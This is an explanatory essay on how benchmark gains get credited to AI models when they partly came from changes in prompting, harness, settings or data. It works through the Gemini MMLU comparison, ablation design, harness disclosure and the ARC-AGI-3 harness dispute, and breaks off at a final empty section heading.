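# Crediting the model for gains that came from prompts, settings, harnesses or data

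## What a benchmark score measures, and how a gain is divided between model and setup

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare systems, and when a new system outscores an old one, they usually credit the new model, meaning the trained network as defined by its weights (the numbers set during training). But the score also depends on how the testers phrase the questions, how many tries they allow, what software they build around the model and how they mark its answers. If some of these choices change along with the model, part of the gain may come from them, and crediting only the model would then overstate its improvement. Poor testing can also make a capable model look weak.

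Google's launch of Gemini in December 2023 is a good first example because Google published nearly all the numbers needed to see the problem. Google's announcement, *Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023), said that Gemini Ultra, the largest version of the new model, had scored 90.0% on a test called MMLU and was the first model to outperform human experts on it. On its product page, Google compared this with 86.4% for GPT-4, the OpenAI model that had held the record, which gave Gemini Ultra a lead of 3.6 percentage points.

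MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. It covers 57 subjects, including elementary mathematics, US history, law and computer science. According to *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), students collected its 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the US medical licensing exam. The test uses 14,079 of these questions, and five more in each subject are set aside as worked examples. The paper estimates expert human performance at 89.8%, about a quarter of a percentage point below Gemini Ultra's score.

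In "5-shot" prompting, the tester puts five questions with their correct answers at the top of the prompt, adds the question that the model has to answer, and takes a letter from A to D as the reply. The examples help to keep the model to the expected format. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, a 2023 post from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, includes an illustration in which a model ranks the right letter above the other three but would have written "Zygote" if left to continue freely. OpenAI used 5-shot prompting for the 86.4% in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), and *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) still uses the format, with five-shot MMLU answers from 4,272 models.

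Google's 90.0% came from a more elaborate procedure called CoT@32, which the technical report *Gemini* describes (Gemini Team, 2023). "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, and 32 is the number of times the model attempts each question this way. If enough of the 32 answers agree, the majority answer counts. Otherwise, the tester discards them and uses the answer that the model gives without written reasoning. The team tuned the threshold for agreement separately for each model on a set of validation questions.

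So the 90.0% and the 86.4% come from different models and different prompting methods. Google disclosed this in a footnote on its product page, "evaluations of previous [state-of-the-art] models use different prompting techniques", and in the main table of its technical report, which gives both models' scores under both methods. With 5-shot prompting, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% and GPT-4 86.4%. With CoT@32, Gemini Ultra scored 90.04% and GPT-4 87.29%. As The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out at the time, Gemini is ahead only under the more complex method. The claim about human experts also depends on the method, since Gemini's 5-shot score is six points below theirs.

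### What goes into a score

A benchmark score measures a model together with its setup, which here means everything besides the model that affects the result: the prompt, the harness, the tools, the token budget, the number of attempts, the task set and the scoring. Epoch AI, a research organization that runs benchmarks independently, examined the benchmarking process and found room for variation at every stage.

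Epoch AI compared the code that four public testing libraries use for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions. All four word the instructions differently, and their default settings for randomness in the model's output range from none to a good deal. When Epoch AI tried various prompts and randomness settings on gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, average scores ran from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, chance alone could produce that spread, and Epoch AI thinks the prompt typically matters little for recent models on simple question-and-answer tests. It mattered more in the past, and it still matters for longer tasks.

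On those longer tasks the model usually works inside a harness (often called a scaffold), the software that gives it tools, memory and prompts and controls when it stops. An MMLU run needs hardly any harness, but Epoch AI ranks the harness as the most influential part of the benchmark setup for tasks such as repairing software. Tools can change what a test measures, because an agent that can search the web will sometimes find a page with the answers.

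The token budget is the maximum amount of text a model may read and write on a task. It can shrink without the tester noticing. Epoch AI found that some companies that host open models cut responses off below their advertised limits, and that others set limits too low for the largest gpt-oss model to finish GPQA-Diamond properly. The number of attempts also varies, and in CoT@32 it is 32. Two groups can quote the same benchmark but have run different parts of it. OpenAI, for example, tested o3 and o4-mini on 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, because of trouble with the infrastructure. To score the answers, a small program may look for a letter in the output, or a second model may read and grade each answer, in which case the choice of grader affects the score.

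A model's score can even depend on which programming interface is used to access it. Epoch AI notes that the Chinese developer MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points on one benchmark between two interfaces to its own model. That figure is extreme, and a developer has some reason to advertise its preferred interface, but a reader who saw only the two scores would probably assume they came from different models.

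A label like "5-shot" doesn't fully specify how a model was tested. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, re-ran 25 models on the whole MMLU test with simple, published prompts, using HELM, Stanford's open testing framework. Many scores were close to those the developers had reported, but others differed by up to five points. Claude 2.1's score fell from 78.5 to 73.5 and GPT-4's from 86.4 to 82.4, while the score of the small open model Gemma 7B rose from 64.3 to 66.1. Gemini Pro, the middle-sized model in the same family as Ultra, has three published 5-shot scores: 71.8 from Google, 70.0 from Mai and Liang, and 65.2 from an outside group whose result they cite.

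Mai and Liang could not use exactly the same prompt for every model. Claude 3 kept replying in full sentences when the test required a single letter, so they added an instruction to answer with only one letter. Keeping the wording identical would have produced a poor measurement of Claude.

Training data shapes the weights, so for the purpose of a score it is part of the model. But people often want to credit something narrower, such as a new architecture or training method, and then a change in the data is another possible cause of the gain. The Gemini Team gives an example from HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion on which GPT-4 had scored 95.3% and Gemini Ultra 87.8%. After a hundred extra training steps on website extracts that correspond to HellaSwag's training set, Gemini Ultra scored 96.0% on the validation questions. The later score used one example in the prompt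 rather than ten, so the rise doesn't measure the effect of the data alone. The team took the result as a sign that such scores depend on what is in the training data, and it called for test sets that have not leaked onto the web. The presence of test questions or answers in the training data is known as contamination.

### Post hoc relabeling

Post hoc relabeling means crediting the model or method, after the result is known, for a gain that came partly or entirely from a change in setup or data. It takes three forms.

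Developers sometimes credit a model for gains from its setup by comparing scores from different setups, as Google's product page did with MMLU. The baseline is the older model or method they compare the new model with. It is scored with one procedure and the new model with another, but both scores appear under one heading. Mai and Liang cite the Gemini launch as their first example of this practice and say it "was not a controlled comparison".

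Another mistake is to change several things at once and credit one of them. Pichai and Hassabis defended the new way of running MMLU by saying that it lets Gemini use its reasoning to "think more carefully before answering difficult questions", which credits the model's reasoning. But the method, CoT@32, combines written reasoning, 32 attempts, a majority vote and a rule for when to ignore the vote and use the answer given without reasoning. An appendix to the technical report gives scores for some of these steps. Gemini Ultra scored 84.0% when it answered directly and 85.0% with 32 reasoned attempts and a plain vote. It reached 90.0% only when the team added the fallback rule. The rule depends on the reasoned attempts, so it doesn't deserve credit for all five points, but "Gemini thinks more carefully" is a poor description of a gain that depends so heavily on a rule for discarding the reasoned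 answer.

A plausible explanation for that pattern is that written reasoning helps on some questions and hurts on others. A plain vote would then raise the score little overall, while a rule that separates the two kinds of question would raise it a lot. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023), an independent study of Gemini Pro and some competitors, found that chain-of-thought prompting lowered some MMLU results, probably because the exam mostly tests knowledge and requires little reasoning.

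The remaining form of this mistake is to treat a change in the test as a change in the model. In 2023, users of Hugging Face's public leaderboard noticed that LLaMA-65B, an open model from Meta, had a much lower MMLU score there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face ran the same weights through three versions of the test code. The original code, from the creators of MMLU, compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the four answer letters and gave a score of 63.6%. Stanford's version had the model write a letter and gave 63.7%. The leaderboard's version, from a library by the non-profit lab EleutherAI, compared the probabilities of the complete answers, letter and text together, and gave 48.8%. The choice of code also changed the ranking, since Falcon-40B, another open model, scored about eight points below LLaMA-65B under the original code and about four points above it under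 the leaderboard's.

Hugging Face describes a hypothetical team that trains a perfect copy of LLaMA-65B, tests it with the leaderboard's code, compares the result with the published figure and concludes that the training went badly wrong. Comparing scores from different evaluation code can also make a model seem to have improved. EleutherAI's contributors soon rewrote their code to match the original, and anyone who compared LLaMA-65B's old leaderboard score with a score from the new code would have seen a gain of roughly 15 points, even though the model's weights had not changed.

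Developers can make unfair comparisons without bad faith. They can spend weeks finding out how to get the best from their own model, but for a competitor's model they often have only one published number. Copying that number is easy and looks fair, since it is the competitor's own. The qualifications are then lost as the result moves from a table to a chart to a news story. The Gemini Team did more than most, running GPT-4 under CoT@32 itself and tuning the threshold for it. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, was harsher about the launch in *Big Tech's LLM evals are just marketing*, but he too allows that large training teams have many ways to raise a score "intentionally or unintentionally". The size of the error doesn't depend on whether Google's marketing staff meant to mislead.

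### Dividing the 3.6 points

How much of Gemini's 3.6-point lead, then, belongs to the model and how much to the setup? Write the score as a function of both, S(model, setup). Rounded to one decimal, the four numbers are:

S(GPT-4, 5-shot) = 86.4
S(Gemini, 5-shot) = 83.7
S(GPT-4, CoT@32) = 87.3
S(Gemini, CoT@32) = 90.0

The headline compares the first score with the last. Two things change between them, and the natural way to divide the difference is to change one at a time and measure how much the score changes at each step.

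Suppose the model changes first. Replacing GPT-4 with Gemini under 5-shot prompting lowers the score from 86.4 to 83.7. Switching Gemini from 5-shot to CoT@32 then raises it to 90.0. In this order, the model contributes −2.7 points and the setup +6.3, for a total gain of 3.6.

If the setup changes first, switching GPT-4 to CoT@32 raises the score from 86.4 to 87.3, so the setup contributes 0.9. Replacing GPT-4 with Gemini under CoT@32 then raises the score from 87.3 to 90.0, so the model contributes 2.7. The total gain is again 3.6.

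Both calculations are correct. They start and finish at the same two numbers and use only scores that Google published, yet in one, switching to the new model lowers the score, and in the other it accounts for three quarters of the gain. They differ because CoT@32 adds 6.3 points to Gemini's score but only 0.9 to GPT-4's. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one change depends on the state of the other. The interaction here is 5.4 points, the difference between those two gains, and is larger than the lead that needs explaining. If CoT@32 had added the same amount to both models, the two calculations would have given the same answer.

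Another option is to list the interaction separately. Starting from GPT-4 with 5-shot prompting, switching only the model to Gemini changes the score by −2.7 points, switching only the setup to CoT@32 changes it by +0.9, and the interaction adds another 5.4, for a total gain of 3.6. This is probably the most honest breakdown, although it still doesn't settle how to divide the 5.4 points between model and setup, since they appear only when Gemini and CoT@32 are used together.

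One compromise is to average the two orders, which splits the interaction equally between model and setup. This average is known in game theory as the Shapley value. The model's share is then the average of −2.7 and +2.7, which is zero, and the setup's share is the average of 6.3 and 0.9, which is 3.6, or the whole lead.

The share is zero because the two models are 2.7 points apart in both setups, in opposite directions, and the gaps cancel. With 14,079 questions, chance alone typically moves a score near 87% by only about 0.3 points, so neither gap looks like noise. The average doesn't help a user choose between the models. On these numbers, someone who plans to ask for quick answers would do better with GPT-4, and someone who can run 32 attempts per question would do better with Gemini.

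Changing the scale can remove some interactions, but not this one. If one model's error rate falls from 40% to 20% and another's from 20% to 10%, the gains differ in points, but both error rates have halved, so there is no interaction when the gains are measured as ratios. A change of scale can remove an interaction in this way only if the same model leads in both setups. Gemini is behind in one setup and ahead in the other, and that remains true on any scale that keeps higher scores higher.

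Biologists know this difficulty from arguments about genes and environment. They often use a statistical technique called analysis of variance to rank causes by importance. The philosopher Northcott, building on a critique Richard Lewontin published in 1974, argues that the technique is ill-suited to that purpose. When two causes interact, asking how much of the outcome is due to each is like asking how much of a field's area is due to its length. We can, however, measure the effect of changing one cause while holding the other at a stated value.

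Dividing a gain quickly becomes more work when more than two parts can change. The model and the seven parts of the setup make eight things that could change between one announcement and the next. They can be changed in 40,320 different orders, and scoring every mix of old and new would take 256 runs, which nobody does for a product launch. Even an ablation, in which researchers remove or change one component at a time, measures each component's effect only with the others as they happen to be.

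Google's appendix lists both models' MMLU scores at each stage of CoT@32. Here they are with the 5-shot scores.

| Setup | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Gemini's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-shot, as in the main table | 83.7 | 86.4 | −2.7 |
| Immediate answer, no written reasoning | 84.0 | 84.2 | −0.2 |
| 32 reasoned attempts, plain vote | 85.0 | 87.3 | −2.3 |
| 32 reasoned attempts, vote with fallback (CoT@32) | 90.0 | 87.3 | +2.7 |

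Each row compares the two models under nominally the same setup, and GPT-4 is ahead in three of the four. GPT-4's entire gain came from the plain vote, and the fallback rule added nothing. Google's researchers devised that rule while working on Gemini, so it may suit Gemini's weaknesses, though the scores alone can't confirm this.

Google's main defense came from its chief scientist, Jeff Dean. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why Are People Bashing Google Gemini if It's Better Than GPT-4?* recounts his reply to critics that the technical report does contain a proper comparison, in which both models use CoT@32 and Gemini wins by 90.04% to 87.29%. Dean was right about that, and a fair headline would have claimed a lead of 2.75 points under CoT@32. But the 5-shot row is an equally proper comparison, and Dean's argument gives no reason to prefer either row.

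GPT-4's two scores may come from different versions of the model. OpenAI obtained the 86.4% on an internal snapshot that outsiders cannot use, as Mai and Liang point out, whereas Google obtained the 87.3% through OpenAI's public interface in November 2023. If the versions differ, the 0.9 points assigned to the setup include some unknown difference between them. The calculation can also be done with the appendix's scores for immediate answers, which are 84.2% for GPT-4 and 84.0% for Gemini. The total gap then becomes 5.8 points. Changing the model first gives −0.2 for the model and +6.0 for the setup; changing the setup first gives +2.7 for the model and +3.1 for the setup. The model's average share rises from zero to about 1.3 points, almost entirely because GPT-4's baseline is different.

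About a week after the launch, Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, published *Steering at the Frontier*, which applied Medprompt to GPT-4. Microsoft researchers had developed Medprompt for medical questions, and it combines the answers from several calls to the model. GPT-4's score rose from 86.4% to 89.1% with five calls and 89.56% with twenty. An extended version, which adds simpler prompts and uses GPT-4's confidence in each candidate answer, reached 90.10%. The work took a couple of days, and the total gain of 3.7 points was slightly larger than Gemini's advertised lead.

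Microsoft called the 90.10% a record. Its margin over Gemini Ultra's 90.04% was eight or nine questions out of 14,079, and the two scores again came from different setups. Lambert objected that Microsoft had no access to Gemini Ultra and could not know how the same prompting would have changed its score. Google did not plan to release Ultra to developers until early the following year. Dividing the gain between model and setup takes four scores, and there were only three because Microsoft could not test Gemini Ultra with Medprompt.

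## First view: a gain is the model's only when everything else is equal

On the strictest view, a gain belongs to a new model or method only if the testers changed nothing else. Microsoft's answer to Google did not include a test of Gemini Ultra with Medprompt, so on this view nobody should have called either model better until that test had been run. This is ordinary experimental method, and its best-known defense in machine learning is a criticism of academic papers rather than product launches.

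In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) described four bad habits of the field, including the failure to identify where a gain came from. They wrote, "Too frequently, authors propose many tweaks absent proper ablation studies." Sometimes a single tweak produces the whole improvement, but readers then believe they need all of them. Peer review may be partly responsible, because reviewers prize technical novelty, and a new architecture looks more novel than cleaner data or a longer search for good hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that researchers fix before training). Lipton and Steinhardt cited a re-test by Melis and colleagues in which a well-tuned older network beat newer designs.

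Wrong credit matters because other people act on it. Woods (2018), in *Expanding search in the space of empirical ML*, pointed out that a paper reporting a benchmark win implies both that its innovation caused the difference and that the innovation would help on similar tasks. If longer tuning caused the difference, a researcher who copies the architecture to a new task may gain nothing, even though the published score was accurate.

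Lipton and Steinhardt urged authors to ask "what worked?" and "why?", not just "how well?". If two papers showed the same improvement, they wanted reviewers to prefer one that reports a simple idea that worked and two that failed over one that combines three ideas without ablations.

Lipton and Steinhardt did not make the rule absolute. They thought ablation can take too many resources and is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method. The breakthrough paper on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, combined several techniques without ablations, and later work found some of them unnecessary. Lipton and Steinhardt accept that waiting for the extra experiments was perhaps not worth it. That is a good reason to publish early, but it is not evidence for the early explanation of why the method worked. Other researchers can use a result straight away without deciding which technique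 produced it.

### Explanations written after the result

Psychologists call a related habit "HARKing", short for "hypothesizing after the results are known". Kerr (1998) coined the term in *HARKing* to describe presenting an explanation that came from the results as if the experiment had been designed to test it.

*HARK Side of Deep Learning* (Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues, 2019) argues that deep learning is prone to this. It describes a routine called "grad student descent", a pun on gradient descent, the standard method of training a neural network. A student starts from an existing system, changes something, measures the score, keeps the change if it helps, and repeats. The student stops once the result is publishable, and then "an explanation is forged".

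A paper can report a correct, reproducible score and still give an unsupported explanation for it. Suppose a team tries twenty changes, and a new type of layer raises the score by one point. The team then explains the gain by saying that the layer captures long-range structure in text. They chose this explanation to fit the result, so the result doesn't test it. If a different change had raised the score, they would have offered a different explanation with equally good support. Perhaps the score rose because the new layer also made the network larger, or because the team spent longer tuning that version. These explanations also fit the gain, and the team ran no experiment to rule them out.

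Trying many variants can also inflate the gain. Suppose that none of the twenty changes has any effect, and that luck typically moves a score by half a point. The best of the twenty will still score about 0.9 points too high on average. The team would be explaining an effect that doesn't exist, which was Kerr's worry. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) quotes him as saying that HARKing "translates Type 1 errors into theory". A Type 1 error is a false positive. The paper adds that machine learning researchers can also pick the metric or the dataset after seeing the results.

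Rubin (2019), in *The Costs of HARKing*, reviewed twelve costs that Kerr had suggested and found them overstated. The 2021 paper holds that every form of HARKing invalidates significance tests, but *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) replies that HARKing affects the theory people draw from a result, not the statistics. On either view, HARKing can undermine the claim "This component caused the gain", because that claim is theoretical.

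Gencoglu and colleagues propose that reviewers judge a paper's hypothesis and experimental design before the experiments begin, and that the journal or conference then publish the paper whatever the results. They admit that the field may not have enough good reviewers for this. An ablation requires less of everyone, since the team can run it after getting the result.

### How to run an ablation

Suppose a team has an agent that repairs software. The team adds a checker that tests each repair and a retry rule that makes the model try again when a repair fails the test. The agent's score rises from 60% to 70%, and the team wants to know why.

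The comparison begins by giving both versions the same test tasks and, if it trains anything, the same training data. The test tasks should also be new to the team. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, recommends tuning on one set of tasks and reporting scores on another.

The old version also needs the same tuning effort. If the team tried forty wordings of the prompt with the new agent, it should try forty with the old version too. A score copied from another paper may not meet this condition. Gencoglu and colleagues list poorly implemented baselines and extra training data among the usual sources of unfair claims to a record.

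A number called the seed determines the random choices made in training, such as the network's starting weights. Gencoglu and colleagues cite work by Reimers and Gurevych in which changing only the seed produced statistically significant differences in the scores of leading methods. The team should therefore also train each version with several seeds and compare the gap in scores between versions with the spread of scores within each. If it is not training anything, it can run each agent several times.

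The team changes components only after that, one at a time. It can remove each from the full system, add each to the baseline, or replace each with a simpler one. Finally, it tests the components in combination. This step is easy to skip, and the following invented scores show why it matters.

| Version of the agent (invented scores) | Score | Compared with the baseline | Compared with the full agent |
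|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60 | – | −10 |
| Checker only | 60 | 0 | −10 |
| Retry rule only | 60 | 0 | −10 |
| Full agent, with both | 70 | +10 | – |

The checker only finds faults, and the retry rule only runs when the checker finds one, so neither improves the score alone. A team that adds each component separately to the baseline will see no improvement and may discard both. A team that removes each one separately from the full agent will see the score drop by 10 points each time, and will credit the two components with 20 points in total when the gain was only 10. If a team adds them in sequence, the second one gets all the credit. Comparing all four rows shows that the gain comes from using both components together.

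A team can make the opposite mistake when two components do the same job. If either alone would raise the score to 70, removing just one from the full agent leaves the score unchanged, and the team may conclude that neither matters.

The remedy is a factorial design, which tests the components in every combination. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, used a factorial ablation for an add-on with four parts that they could switch on or off. That gives sixteen possible versions, and running each five times would take 80 runs. A fractional design saves money by running only some of the combinations, but it can't tell some interactions apart.

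The results of even a complete ablation apply only to the tasks it used. When Ho and colleagues moved their add-on to a fluid-dynamics simulator, the most useful part was a check that stopped the agent from finishing with files missing. On a molecular-dynamics simulator, the gain came from stored notes and document search.

### The same harness for every model

Under the strict view, testers should treat an agent's model as one component, changing it while keeping the harness the same. Several organizations now do roughly this, including ARC Prize, which runs a series of reasoning tests, and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* tests models on 731 programming tasks. It runs every model in Terminus-2, a plain harness that offers a command line and no special tools, "to ensure a fair comparison". *Claw-Eval* (2026) also uses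 one harness, with no model-specific code. It avoids commercial harnesses such as Claude Code because they change between releases, which makes old scores impossible to reproduce.

Keeping everything else equal requires deciding what counts as part of the harness. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which compares harnesses rather than models, lists what it holds fixed: the tasks, the model, the software that serves it, its context window (how much text it can take in at once), the deadline and the seeds. Prompts, tool formats, and the rules for retrying and stopping count as part of the harness and change with it.

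*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest statement of this view for agents. It argues that on long tasks, and among models of similar strength, the harness often affects the score more than the choice of model does. It says readers should treat agent leaderboards as "incomplete and potentially misleading" until developers disclose their harnesses. The paper accepts two kinds of comparison. In a locked-harness test, every model runs in one specified harness. In a factorial test, several models run in several harnesses, and the testers report how much of the variation in scores comes from the model, the harness and the interaction between them. The smallest valid factorial test has two models and two harnesses, which gives four scores, as in the Gemini calculation.

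Zhang and colleagues tried the factorial test with three models and three harnesses on 100 programming tasks, running each pairing twice. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while models in the same harness differed by at most 5 points. Every pair of models changed order at least once across the harnesses. But the team picked models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard and built harnesses that ranged from a bare loop to one with self-checks and rollback, so the harness was likely to matter more. Some of the reversals depend on half-point gaps, which could easily be chance with 100 tasks. The experiment is therefore more useful as an example of how to make the comparison than as an estimate of how large harness effects usually are.

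Their disclosure form, the Harness Card, has seven headings:

- execution (the time and step limits, for example)
- tools
- context (what the model sees and what the harness drops)
- scheduling, including retries
- observability (logs and other records)
- verification
- governance, meaning permissions and human approval

A card filled in at publication may not be enough, because some agents can now edit their own tools and settings while they work. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) therefore proposes also recording the configuration at the start of each run, any important changes during it, and the state at the end. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) focuses on the records of the runs themselves, since two groups can score the same behavior differently if they apply different reporting rules.

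### How much benchmark papers disclose

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, started from two reports that gave nominally the same model SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart. After an afternoon of reading, they knew that the harnesses differed but still didn't know which score to cite.

They then audited the papers that introduced twelve well-known benchmarks, eight for agents and four older static ones such as MMLU. They scored each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 in each of five categories: the identity of the benchmark, the harness, the settings used to run the model, the cost, and a breakdown of failures. The harness category did not apply to the static benchmarks. The mean score was 0.38 for the agent papers and 0.66 for the static ones. No agent paper gave the cost of running the models, and none earned full marks for the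 harness, mainly because none supplied a fixed identifier for the exact software environment.

In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's own table, the agent mean without the harness category is 0.36, which contradicts their claim that this category lowers the mean. The agent papers did worse on cost, identifying the benchmark version and failures, and slightly better on the model's settings.

This was a small pilot. One auditor scored every paper in a single pass, and several marks were judgment calls. The audit covered only the papers that introduced the benchmarks. Later papers that report agents' scores on those benchmarks may describe their harnesses in more detail, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi expect that some do. A paper with a low mark left details out, but its experiments may still have been careful.

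Developers have a commercial reason to leave details out, because a full description of a harness can reveal design choices they regard as trade secrets. Gertler and colleagues found no law that requires the common record they propose, although some AI laws require other documentation. They think pressure to disclose will most likely come from leaderboard operators who reject entries that lack these details and from large customers who require them before they buy. Public descriptions could omit source code and private prompts if authorized auditors can check them.

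### Is a common setup neutral?

The main objection to this view is that a shared harness may suit some models better than others, as CAIS's own results illustrate. OpenAI reported 57.7% for GPT-5.4 on SWE-Bench Pro, and Anthropic reported 53.4% for Claude Opus 4.6. The order reversed in CAIS's common harness, where GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% and Claude 56.7%. When CAIS ran GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding harness, its score rose to 54.7%. The smallest GPT-5.4 model gained far more from the switch, rising from 37.4% to 52.1%.

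One likely reason is that developers train models with particular harnesses, as Gertler and colleagues note. A model trained with one set of tools may do worse when it has only a command line. Giving every model the same harness can therefore favor a model that is already used to it.

*Claw-Eval* gives two pieces of evidence that its harness does not favor Claude. Models from other families lead on some measures, and several of them make fewer malformed tool calls than Claude. This rules out a large bias toward Claude, but a model can format its tool calls correctly and still perform below its best.

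A shared harness can also hide real differences between models. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares harnesses that leave different amounts of work to the model. The models tied when the harness performed every critical step, and differences appeared only when they had to do everything themselves. But the weakest models then failed even at mechanical chores such as copying out records, so it was hard to tell whether poor decisions were to blame for their results.

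Zhang and colleagues grant that any standard harness contains choices that favor some models, and they respond by publishing theirs. A reader who knows that GPT-5.4 had only a command line can give the result less weight, but somebody has to run a second harness to show how much less. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a controlled study on a test for general-purpose assistants, calls a comparison of two models in two different harnesses "close to uninterpretable". It recommends running at least one alternative harness to see whether the headline number holds.

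Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, explain why a larger benchmark can't replace that second harness. They measure how reliably a leaderboard ranks models on a scale from 0 to 1. With t tasks and h harnesses, the formula is:

reliability = M / (M + MT/t + MH/h + R/(th))

M is the variance due to lasting differences between models. MT is the variance that arises because different models do well on different tasks, MH is the variance that arises because different models do well with different harnesses, and R is the remaining variance. As the number of tasks, t, grows, the terms divided by t shrink toward zero, but MH/h doesn't change, because h is the number of harnesses. If M and MH are equal, reliability can't exceed 0.5 with one harness, however many tasks the testers add. The limit rises to 0.67 with two harnesses and 0.8 with four.

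Across nine agent benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues estimated reliabilities of 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking pairings of model and harness, but only 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking models alone. Adding unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. Most of these benchmarks had data from only two harnesses and none had more than three, so the estimates for individual benchmarks are imprecise. But the formula implies a limit on how much extra tasks can help whenever some models suit some harnesses better than others.

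Testing in several harnesses does not have to be expensive. Zhang and colleagues ran all nine pairings for about $216, whereas the full set of runs that Hardy and colleagues analyzed cost more than $47,000.

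## Second view: capability belongs to the model in a setup that suits it

People usually run a language model inside a harness, and developers often train the model with that harness in mind. On the second view, a test should therefore give each model a setup that suits it. If the setup disables something the model normally relies on, a low score points to a fault in the setup. Two models tested this way may run in different harnesses, which the strict view doesn't allow.

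OpenAI made this argument in July 2026 about ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from ARC Prize on which OpenAI's models had done badly. The dispute is a good test of the view because ARC Prize later tested one model on the same games in two harnesses and published the scores.

### The games and the score

An ARC-AGI-3 game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. The player presses keys or clicks on cells without being told the rules or the goal. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which rewinding creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path, so the player has to plan where each ghost will stand to hold a switch open. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

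*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the paper that introduced the test, describes 135 games. Of these, 25 are public and demonstrate the format, and *Schema* (2026) counts 183 levels in them. ARC Prize uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models and keeps the other 55 for a competition. It tried each game on ten members of the public and kept only those that at least two people finished.

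The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If people typically finish a level in h actions and the model takes a, the model's score for that level is

min((h/a)², 1.15)

or zero if it doesn't finish. A model that uses twice as many actions as people do earns 25%, and one that uses ten times as many earns 1%. The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice and so on, and it can't exceed the share of the weight that belongs to completed levels. In a six-level game the weights add up to 21. A model that finishes two levels at the human pace, uses twice the human number of actions on the third and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25)/21, or about 18%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

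A model that forgets what it has learned loses points under this rule both because it wastes actions on the levels it finishes and because it finishes fewer levels.

At launch, ARC Prize gave every model the same short prompt and no tools, and the best model scored 0.50%. It also kept scores from special harnesses off its official leaderboard. It chose these rules to measure how a model handles an unfamiliar problem without help, like a person visiting its testing center for the first time.

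### OpenAI's experiment in July

In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning traces and attributed the failures to the models. GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43%, often stated the right idea but didn't commit to it. In one game it noticed that objects moved as mirror images, but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. ARC Prize described this as a failure to compress observations into a theory.

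In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI identified the harness as another possible cause. OpenAI trains its models to reason privately before they reply and to keep that reasoning in the conversation. ARC Prize's official harness discarded the reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

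OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarizes a long history instead of deleting the oldest part. Both are ordinary settings in OpenAI's API (the interface other software uses to access the model), and OpenAI uses both in ChatGPT and Codex. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

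Sol's weights were the same in both runs, so the 25-point difference came from the setup. This result also weakens ARC Prize's diagnosis of GPT-5.5, since a model that loses its reasoning after every move will have trouble sticking to an idea. But the experiment used a different model, so it can't show how much of GPT-5.5's trouble had the same cause.

Five days before this result, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had set a record of 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Sol's 38.3% beat it. But Opus 5 had played the semi-private games in the official harness, while Sol had played the public games in OpenAI's. The choice of games matters too, since Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and only 7.8% on the semi-private ones in the official harness. ARC Prize's launch paper calls the public games easier,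 while its current testing policy calls them harder, so a score on one set is a poor guide to the other.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted much of OpenAI's argument. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general-purpose settings open to all API users. He saw "a potential parity issue" if different companies use different settings, but thought this acceptable as long as the settings and the cost are clear.

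### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

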